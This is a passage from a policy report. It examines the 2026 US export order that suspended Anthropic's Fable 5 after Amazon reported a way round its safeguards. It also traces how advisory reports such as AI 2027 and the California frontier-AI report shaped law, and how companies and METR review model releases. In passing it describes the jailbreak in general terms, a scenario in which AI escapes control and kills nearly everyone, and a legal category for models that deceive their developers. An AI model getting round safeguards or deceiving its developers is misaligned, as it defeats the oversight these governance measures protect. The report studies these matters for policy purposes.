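In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about the report that Jassy had raised concerns before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of letting the model spread. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department, CAISI, handled assessments.

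As Kessler described it, CAISI assesses a model and BIS decides what to do. But little information about American tests is public, and in the reported exchange he did not say that CAISI had tested Fable 5 before 12 June or what it had found.

| Tester | What it examined | When | What the public knows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, agency not named | Fable 5's original safeguards | In the weeks before 9 June | That the tests took place | Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) |
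| Amazon | Fable 5's original safeguards | By 11 June | An outline of the method and results | Anthropic |
| NSA | Amazon's findings | By 12 June | That officials felt they had "proof" | *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* |
| CAISI | The original and the new safeguards | By 30 June, starting date unknown | Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion | Anthropic |

CAISI may well have run the pre-launch tests, since it is the government's usual tester, but Anthropic did not name the agency. Kessler's account is harder to follow because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so before 12 June, the department either overruled its own testers or was worried about something other than the safeguards. If they examined the old safeguards only after the order, the order cannot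 have been based on that examination. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting praise, and CAISI, which has stopped publishing, is poorly placed to correct a misleading summary.

Both accounts could be true if CAISI measured the model's hacking abilities before the launch and found them dangerous, but officials accepted Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards would contain them. Amazon's report would then have given officials new information that shook their confidence in the safeguards. Kessler could truthfully say that the order rested on an evaluation of the model, even though a company's phone call had prompted it.

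The timing supports the idea that Amazon's warning triggered the order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch date several times and that officials had not objected. Officials imposed the order within a day of Amazon's call and lifted it after Anthropic built a filter against the technique in Amazon's report.

Other causes may have made the response faster or harsher. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays a Washington Post report suggesting the directive may have been ready before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the same technique, though Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. The Pentagon was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated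 the export order as proof that he had been right to cut ties with the company, while David Sacks, who had led the White House's AI policy, denied any connection. The fix may not have been the only reason for the reversal either, since Lutnick's letter of 26 June also cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future releases.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and name everyone who had taken part in them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard. They wanted answers by 26 June, but Kessler's reported testimony in July still did not provide them.

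### More access, less independence

Anthropic offered American testers more after the export order, although sceptics of giving assessors power expect companies to hide things from testers who can hurt them. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and significant computing power for government tests and research. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly because the government asked it to, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary framework.

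Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make companies less open with the government. A developer may keep the new promises and hand over its models on schedule, but still hesitate to volunteer news of a flaw after seeing a rival lose its best product within a day. Such reluctance would be hard to detect from outside. Testers that rely on a developer's computing power also have a reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever their legal position.

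The voluntary framework was ready in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not published it. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, could not tell which models it covers, who has seen it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question mattered to UK AISI, which had lost early access to new American models in September at the White House's request. Kessler had hinted at consequences for developers that stay outside the framework, but a developer that has not seen it cannot know what would count as staying outside.

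Meanwhile, CAISI became weaker. The administration fired its director in April, days after he started, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November, the unit had been renamed CAISSI and the head of NIST was its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the administration had recently asked the unit's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others hoped that closeness to the president would bring the unit more attention and perhaps more money.

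Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding. The former officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the unit. But two of the usual protections are missing. CAISSI does not publish its reports, so outside researchers cannot compare them with their own tests and notice a conclusion that does not fit. Its reporting line is informal, so Congress cannot even see who is entitled to give the testers instructions. CAISSI stopped publishing before the export order, so the order cannot have caused that change. More probably, both followed from the alarm about Mythos earlier in the year, which made model testing a matter of national security.

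### Weighing the order

People who think findings should be backed by enforcement power can cite the case of Fable 5. UK AISI's findings did not delay the model's release. Amazon's researchers later reported a technique that, by Anthropic's account, seems less serious than what UK AISI had found, and the model was offline within a day. A better filter followed in under three weeks.

The order's effect on public safety is less clear. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, an attacker who lost Fable 5 had plenty of substitutes. Defenders lost the model too. Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the order took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Many of the signatories work in the industry.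 Their objection would fail if the government had evidence that a foreign group was already using the technique, but officials have not shown any.

There are good reasons to keep some of that evidence secret. Criminals can use a working method for getting round a model's safeguards until the developer blocks it. Publishing the NSA's benchmark could reveal which weaknesses American spies know about, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. If officials had to publish all their evidence before acting, they might have to choose between helping attackers and leaving a dangerous model on sale.

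The government withheld more than this argument justifies. On the night of the order, Anthropic had described the method in general terms as essentially asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. After the new filter went in, the details were even less useful to an attacker. The department could have named the testers, dated their work and reported how severe they thought the flaw was without revealing any prompts. UK AISI did much of this in its statement on the same model, reporting how long its testers had taken and roughly how far they had got.

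Secrecy also harms security. On 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites the serious security flaws that CAISI had published in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. Budd supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI.

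*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling reports like Amazon's. They would reproduce the technique, try it on other companies' models, judge how severe it was and decide what the public could safely learn. Severity would depend on how many kinds of request the technique unlocks, whether it works in long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the resulting information is, and how many people could use it. Officials would still make the final decision, but they would have to make it with a shared assessment of the threat in front of them.

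In June, the comparison with other models would have mattered most, because Anthropic's whole defence depended on it. It can also be done quickly. By the night of the order, Anthropic had already checked Amazon's results against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models. Speed matters because officials could not leave a model running while testers worked through a list if a flaw were letting criminals attack hospitals. Lutnick's controls applied "until further notice" and lasted 18 days, and the law did not require him to publish a comparison by the government at any point in that time.

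## Reports and scenarios that reached governments

Governments can choose whether to adopt a report, whereas Anthropic had to obey the export order of June 2026 within hours. Between 2020 and 2025, five reports and scenarios about advanced AI reached senior decision-makers in Washington, London and Sacramento, with very different results.

| Document | Who asked for it | Who could act on it | Main message | What governments did |
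|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, final report (2021) and earlier memos | Congress | Congress, the Pentagon, the White House | Spend more and organise better to stay ahead of China | Congress put more than 19 recommendations into one defence act |
| Gladstone AI, *Defense in Depth* (2024) | The State Department | Congress, the president | Limit the training of the most powerful models by law | Passed no such limit |
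| Matt Clifford, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) | The British prime minister | Ministers | Build and use more AI | Agreed to 47 of 50 recommendations |
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) | The governor | The legislature, the governor | Make developers disclose risks, and check what they disclose | Passed SB 53, which weakens or omits some of the advice |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Nobody | The White House, AI companies | Superhuman AI may arrive within years and escape control | The vice president read it |

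### A commission that worked to Congress's timetable

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act of August 2018 and told it to recommend next steps to Congress and the administration, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other 14 members came from government, universities and industry, and included Andy Jassy of Amazon, who, five years after the commission closed, raised the alarm about Fable 5.

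The commission could only advise, but it planned its work around legislators. In 2020 it began releasing recommendations every quarter. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explains that the final report was not due until March 2021, and by then it would have missed that year's budget and defence bills. NSCAI's *Final Report* included draft legislative text. In it, the commission's executive director wrote that members of Congress and their staff had "worked closely" with the commission, and that government departments had lent it personnel.

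The annual defence bill suited this approach because it is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, which is why *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls it a key opportunity for AI legislation. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through it (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). When the House debated the bill for fiscal 2021, a member said that it implemented a number of provisions from the group "led by Eric Schmidt and Bob Work", the commission's chair and vice-chair (Congressional Record, 2020). Among other changes, the act made the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. President Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

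Shortly before the commission closed in October 2021, ExecutiveGov reported that, by the commission's own count, that act contained more than 19 of its recommendations. The newsletter article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) claims that the commission's recommendations were in over 190 laws in 2021 alone. That cannot be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws of any kind that year.

The statement in the House and the early memos are good evidence that the commission influenced the act, but weaker evidence that its arguments about AI persuaded Congress. The same act was set to include 25 of the 52 legislative recommendations of another commission, on cybersecurity, which Congress had also created two years earlier. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, contrasted this with a historical rate of about 31% for commissions not prompted by a disaster. Both commissions did well with the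 same sponsor and the same bill, so that arrangement probably helped them both.

Congress was less willing to provide money. The final report urged it to double annual non-defence spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but actual spending never came close. The commission had spent its last six months trying to get specific proposals into the next defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

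### A commissioned warning that changed no law

In November 2022, the State Department commissioned a report on the dangers of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a small American company. The report, *Defense in Depth*, came out in March 2024 and warned that people could use advanced AI as a weapon or lose control of it. It recommended that Congress create a new AI agency, make it illegal to train models above a set level of computing power without permission, and consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights. The department said the report did not represent its views.

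Congress had passed none of this by December 2026. The report also called for tighter controls on exports of AI chips. The government later tightened them, but it had introduced the main controls in October 2022, a month before it commissioned the report.

The State Department had no authority to license the training of AI models inside the United States, so only others could carry out the advice it had paid for. The advice also went far beyond what any branch of government was considering. Either could explain the outcome.

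Mark Beall, one of Gladstone's founders, made a more modest request to Congress in June 2025. At *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, he said the United States was in two races, a commercial one with China and a race "toward artificial superintelligence", which he described as humanity against time. He asked for a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of models or weaponise them. A year later, Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. This covers only part of what Beall wanted, and the two months of alarm about Mythos Preview before the order are a likelier cause than his testimony.

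### Britain's 47 agreements

Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote that his government commissioned a plan from Matt Clifford, the technology entrepreneur who chaired ARIA, "within days of our election" in July 2024. The plan was mainly about economic growth. It contained 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills, regulation and the use of AI in public services. The government published its response on the same day as the plan, 13 January 2025.

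The UK government's response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), marks 47 of the 50 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree". Those two concern a dataset of British media for training AI and immigration routes for AI graduates. To the remaining one, on copyright rules for text and data mining, the government replied only that it had launched a consultation. The response is more qualified than the account by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025), which wrote that the government would implement all 50.

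Many of the agreements commit the government to very little. The science department gave identical replies to six recommendations about data, saying it would explore how to take them forward. Clifford advised the government to procure smartly from the AI industry, and the department agreed to "procure smartly from the AI ecosystem". These replies are formal answers, the third step of uptake, and don't show whether any decision changed.

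A year later, ministers said in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report that they had met 38 of the 50 commitments. They had designated five "AI Growth Zones" with easier access to power and planning permission, and set aside up to £500 million for a unit that invests in British AI companies. Li (2026) objected in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that the count measures activity, not economic results. The government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

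The best evidence that the plan changed something is government spending on computers. In August 2024, the new government shelved about £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, because its predecessor had not set aside the money. Five months later, it accepted Clifford's target of expanding public computing capacity for AI twentyfold by 2030, and it has since promised £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Scientists and companies had also complained about the cuts, so Clifford may have strengthened a case that others were already making.

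Before the plan, Labour had made other commitments in its 2024 manifesto, including a National Data Library and binding rules for the most powerful AI models. Clifford had asked the government only to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute. In reply, ministers said they would consult on legislation and intended to make the institute a statutory body. The institute got £240 million, so ministers could truthfully say they had followed Clifford's recommendation. But they had not made it a statutory body, and in the summer of 2026 they were still defending voluntary testing.

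### California's expert report

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whatever they were used for. But he also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and asked three experts for a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

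Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report sets out eight principles, which favour public disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. It does not argue for or against any particular bill.

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes that version as largely a whistleblower bill, without the reporting and auditing rules of the vetoed SB 1047. The February version also kept CalCompute, SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster. Wiener added much of the rest of the bill in July. He told an Assembly committee that he had found "very solid policy recommendations" in the report and incorporated them (CalMatters' *Assembly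 Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and justify any major change to it within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Anthropic used the same figures in the federal bill it drafted a year later.

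All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. In the chemical-weapon case, the company would not have to report the flaw as an incident, because nobody had been hurt. It would still have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model, and it could be penalised for ignoring its own framework.

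*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, matches many of the bill's provisions to passages in the expert report and lists what legislators removed.

| Subject | What the experts advised | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers should reveal risks and what they do about them | Published frameworks and reports on each model |
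| Incidents | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers must report; members of the public may |
| Models used only inside a company | Oversight of internal testing and safety controls | Large developers send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
| Outside evaluation | Independent checks on developers' safety claims | No audits; large developers describe their use of outside evaluators |
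| Whistleblowers | Consider broad protection, including for contractors | Protection for employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Who is covered | Avoid thresholds based on the size of the company | The heaviest duties depend on revenue |
| Keeping up to date | Build in ways to change the thresholds | A state department recommends changes each year; legislators decide |

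Of the provisions in Wiener's SB 53, incident reporting most closely matches the experts' report. SB 1047 would also have required developers to report incidents, but SB 53 follows the experts' specific design by combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public. The whistleblower provisions and CalCompute were in SB 53 before the experts published a draft, so they cannot have come from the report.

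Legislators also had reason to exaggerate the report's role. After the veto, Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and he told the committee he had to make sure the administration was "on board". Crediting the governor's own experts made the bill harder to veto. The committee also names SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act as inspirations. Opponents used the report too. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted its warning about company-size thresholds in arguing against the bill.

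Industry pressure explains the final text better than the report does. Amendments in early September removed the audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. The San Francisco Public Press found that companies had pressed Wiener's team over the risk of bad publicity and leaked trade secrets. KQED drew a similar conclusion in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

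Still, the report probably helped California get a law at all. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, so a report with her name on it could reassure people who had opposed that bill. Wiener had shown in 2024 that he was willing to legislate without the experts, but Newsom was the obstacle. When Newsom signed the law, his office linked it to the report he had requested (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). He might have signed a weak transparency bill anyway, since he had said in his veto message that he wanted safeguards. But the report gave him a public reason to sign a bill in 2025 after vetoing one on the same subject in 2024.

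### A scenario without a sponsor

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, an unsolicited scenario, in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that depends on donations. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems surpass humans at almost everything. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

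"AI 2027" explained that the heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level AI within about five years, yet hardly anyone had described in detail what that would be like. Writing out each step forced its writers to confront questions that a general warning can avoid, such as how and when a government would react. They compared the exercise to military war games. They said they were trying to predict events, not recommend them, and offered prizes for rival scenarios.

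The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development if the technology became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Some people who worried about AI risk thought the scenario had failed, since Vance saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others were encouraged that he had not dismissed the idea. American policymakers had worried about competition with China for years, so his concern did not come from the scenario.

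The administration did not change course afterwards. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on removing barriers to innovation, building infrastructure and exporting American technology, although it also told CAISI to evaluate frontier models. In Sacramento, the committee's analysis of SB 53 cites *AI 2027* in a footnote about when human-level AI might arrive, and the AI Futures Project registered support for the bill. Officials read and cited the scenario, but no public evidence shows that it changed a decision. It may have changed how Vance thinks about the risk, which is the kind of slow influence Carol Weiss described, but his remarks are too brief to tell.

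### Do readers reward vivid dates?

Clifford and the California experts could count on a prime minister and a governor to read their reports. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to find their own readers, and a story with a date in its title is easier to remember than a probability distribution. That date, 2027, was earlier than Kokotajlo's central estimate. When the scenario came out, he thought human-level AI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but he gave it only even odds of arriving by 2028.

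Adding details to a scenario can also make it more convincing to many readers, even though it makes the scenario less likely to be right. Suppose a scenario has ten turning points, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step looks likely, but the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

Bommasani and colleagues had less need for drama. They wrote that experts disagree about whether human-level AI is possible and when it might come, and they gave no date. Commissioned reports can also be vivid, and so can politicians. At the hearing where Beall testified, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to explain artificial general intelligence. Relying on readers probably encourages drama, but other writers and speakers have reasons to use it too.

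Dated forecasts have the advantage that people can check them. During 2025, the authors delayed their estimates by several years. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the update's authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

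An official who had read only the original in April 2025 would have missed both changes. If that official was planning a new regulator in late 2025, they might have thought they had less time than the authors then believed. A sponsor can ask for an update to a report it commissioned, but an author who wrote without a commission has to get readers' attention again when the report changes.

### Why governments adopted some reports

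The most obvious difference between the cases is whether a sponsor had the power to carry out the advice. Congress, Starmer and Newsom could each act on the report they had requested. The State Department could not, and *AI 2027* had no sponsor. But the three powerful sponsors also received advice that suited them. Congress already wanted to compete with China, Starmer wanted growth, and Newsom wanted safeguards that the technology industry could accept. Comparing the five cases therefore cannot separate the effect of a sponsor's power from the effect of welcome advice.

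Comparing recommendations within one report is more useful than comparing different reports, because the sponsor is the same. Congress accepted the NSCAI's proposed changes to government organisation but not its proposed $32 billion research budget. The British government reported meeting 76% of its commitments but only half of those on regulation. California kept the proposal for disclosure but not the one for independent audits. A powerful sponsor gets a report considered, but the sponsor's existing aims and the cost of each proposal seem to determine how much of it is adopted.

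A report can also look influential because later policy agrees with it, even when the report changed nothing. Representative Jay Obernolte co-led a House task force that made 89 recommendations on AI in December 2024. At a hearing in January 2026, he said that many of them aligned with the White House's plan of July 2025 (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). He did not claim that the White House had taken the ideas from his task force. Both documents support a shared research computing service and a federal centre for evaluating models, but these institutions already existed.

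Draft legal text helps advice spread because busy legislators can copy it. In late 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing a stricter AI safety bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to reporting cited by the Public Press. The stricter bill's sponsors resisted and kept some of its stronger provisions. Advisers don't have to supply draft text, though, since the California experts wrote no bill and Wiener's staff drafted one for them.

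Timing mattered in both legislatures. The NSCAI published early enough for the defence bill, and the California report came out when Wiener already had a suitable bill in progress. A delay of a few weeks could have pushed the California recommendations into the next session. Even so, Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin complained that the committee had only about a week to digest the new material.

Publicity had the least effect. *AI 2027* and Gladstone's report both attracted wide press coverage, but neither led to a law. The NSCAI's quarterly memos supplied text for a law, though few people outside Washington noticed them. These are only five cases, and people know about them partly because officials noticed them. A study of all the reports that governments ignored might show that publicity at least makes a report more likely to be read.

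### Influence without accountability

Critics object that privately funded people can shape public policy even though voters did not elect them and cannot remove them. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through another non-profit. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also argued that strict licensing of AI would protect the leading companies, some of which had ties to the same donors.

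The objection applies at least as strongly to industry. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt kept investing in AI companies while he chaired the NSCAI. Commissioners from Amazon, Google and Oracle advised the government to buy more of what their employers sold. Clifford became the prime minister's AI adviser after writing the plan, so he helped carry out his own recommendations. He later planned to take the senior job at Anthropic that Chi Onwurah objected to.

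Defenders reply that Congress, ministers and governors make the decisions, not their advisers, and that voters can remove them. Fellows work for the legislators who host them, and those legislators are free to ignore their advice. Defenders add that shutting out non-profits would leave legislators more dependent on companies, which have more money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into a political group that fought New York's bill.

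That reply is persuasive only if the public can find out who gave what advice. When the Public Press asked who had requested the September amendments to SB 53, Wiener said he could not recall the details and his office declined to answer. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from lobby groups but no direct communications with Wiener. In Britain, Clifford's plan and the government's reply came out together, so outsiders cannot tell whether ministers accepted his advice or he had first adjusted it to what they would accept.

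The law can require more openness from advisers a government appoints than from private groups. After the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued the NSCAI, a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the commission had to hold open meetings and publish its records. A private group that sends a senator a draft amendment has no such duty. *AI 2027* appeared with its forecasting methods, although no such rule required it, and this gave critics far more to examine than Wiener's office provided about the September amendments.

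## Reviewers inside and around AI companies

A company's chief executive can hold back a model on the day a tester reports a flaw, without waiting for a law or a regulator. The reviewers closest to that decision work for the company or are invited by it. They have changed companies' tests and reports. The evidence that they have changed a release is much weaker, even after Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026.

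### Who decides at three companies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive or a delegate decides, but the board can reverse the decision. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring on terms that gave the board's Safety and Security Committee a stronger power. The committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

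Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Staff experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group without a financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

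The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already create. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to order an outside review of any report, and it approves the reviewers.

Google DeepMind is less specific about who decides. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, staff must write a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) for a model that reaches one of the company's danger thresholds. A corporate governance body must accept the safety case before general release. The February 2025 version lists three internal councils as examples but doesn't identify which one makes the final decision.

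| Company | Person or body | Task | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff | Report on abilities and safeguards | Advisory |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Recommends whether the safeguards are good enough | Advisory |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | Decides on release | Deciding |
| OpenAI | Board and its safety committee | Can reverse the decision or halt a release | Deciding |
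| Anthropic | Staff experts | Draft the Risk Report | Advisory |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the report and the plans that depend on it | Deciding |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the decision, and must approve a case based on rivals' risks | Deciding in that case only |
| Anthropic | Outside reviewers | Publish comments on the report | Advisory |
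| Google DeepMind | Testing staff | Write the safety case | Advisory |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance body | Accepts or rejects the safety case | Deciding |

Any board can also replace its chief executive, but this power may be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. A board that halted a release against the wishes of staff and investors could face the same pressure, although the OpenAI dispute was not about a particular release.

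### A study of twelve safety frameworks

In December 2025, researchers from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and backed each of the 780 scores with reasons and quotations from the framework.

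Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18% overall and 20% for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. That 55-point gap was the widest in any part of the study, perhaps because companies can borrow governance rules from older industries, while methods for measuring AI risks are still under development.

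Most of the twelve companies scored zero on whether they have a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

The researchers scored documents, so a careful company could score lower than a careless one with a longer framework. They also measured companies against an ideal that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. Anthropic, the top scorer, rewrote its policy two months later, so its score is already out of date.

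### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Each capability threshold came with required safeguards, and if a model crossed a threshold before they were ready, the company had to hold the model back until they were. However, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival crossed the same threshold without equivalent protection.

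The rewrite of 24 February removed the unilateral promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

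Crossing a threshold now triggers planned safeguards and a published argument about risk. Anthropic promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead and is about to develop one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. It also promises a delay if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risks of such models and it cannot yet do the same. Otherwise, it may choose whether to pause. The company still plans to keep its filters against help with chemical weapons, so the change would matter less in the chemical-weapon case than in one about automated research.

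The timing of the rewrite invites suspicion. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the company dropped a promise it might soon have had to keep. The timing doesn't refute the company's argument about rivals, which would apply whenever it made the change.

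Under the July policy, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, so that two years' normal progress happens in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year (nine times nine) rather than 18-fold.

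On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. According to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain.

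Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the research threshold, and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. Anthropic could argue that none of its existing models has reached it, even though the company as a whole has met the threshold.

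### What METR may see and publish

METR, the non-profit evaluator, has gained much more access to AI companies since 2025, and more freedom to publish what it learns.

| Review | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published October 2025 | The method and results of one set of experiments | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | Each company could redact its own information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report |
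| Acceleration of research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data on models, computing and staff, and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

OpenAI also had control over a review of another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR, which evaluated the model, disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

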